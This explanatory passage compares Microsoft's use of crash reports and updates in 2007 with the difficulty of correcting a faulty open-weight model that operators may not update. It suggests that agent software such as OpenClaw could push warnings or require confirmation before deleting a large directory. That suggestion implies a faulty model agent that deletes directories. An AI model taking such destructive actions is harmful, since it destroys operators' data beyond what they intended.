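After a fault is found, it still has to be corrected on other people's machines. Microsoft could do this because it distributed updates as well as collecting crash reports. In February 2007, malicious software made the Windows desktop crash repeatedly, and affected computers sent almost 1.2 million reports a day. Microsoft released a fix through its update service, and within three days the daily number fell below 100,000.

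The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but it cannot make operators install them. Operators who have fine-tuned their copies may have to repeat the fine-tuning, and others may decide the fault is too rare to justify updating.

The agent software may offer a quicker remedy. OpenClaw's daily update check can send the operator a short note along with the latest version number. Its developers could use the note to warn about a faulty model, or release a version that asks for confirmation before deleting a large directory. This would reduce the damage even if the operator kept the old weights. But the developers don't know which model each operator uses, so they would have to send the warning to everyone. Operators can also turn the daily check off.
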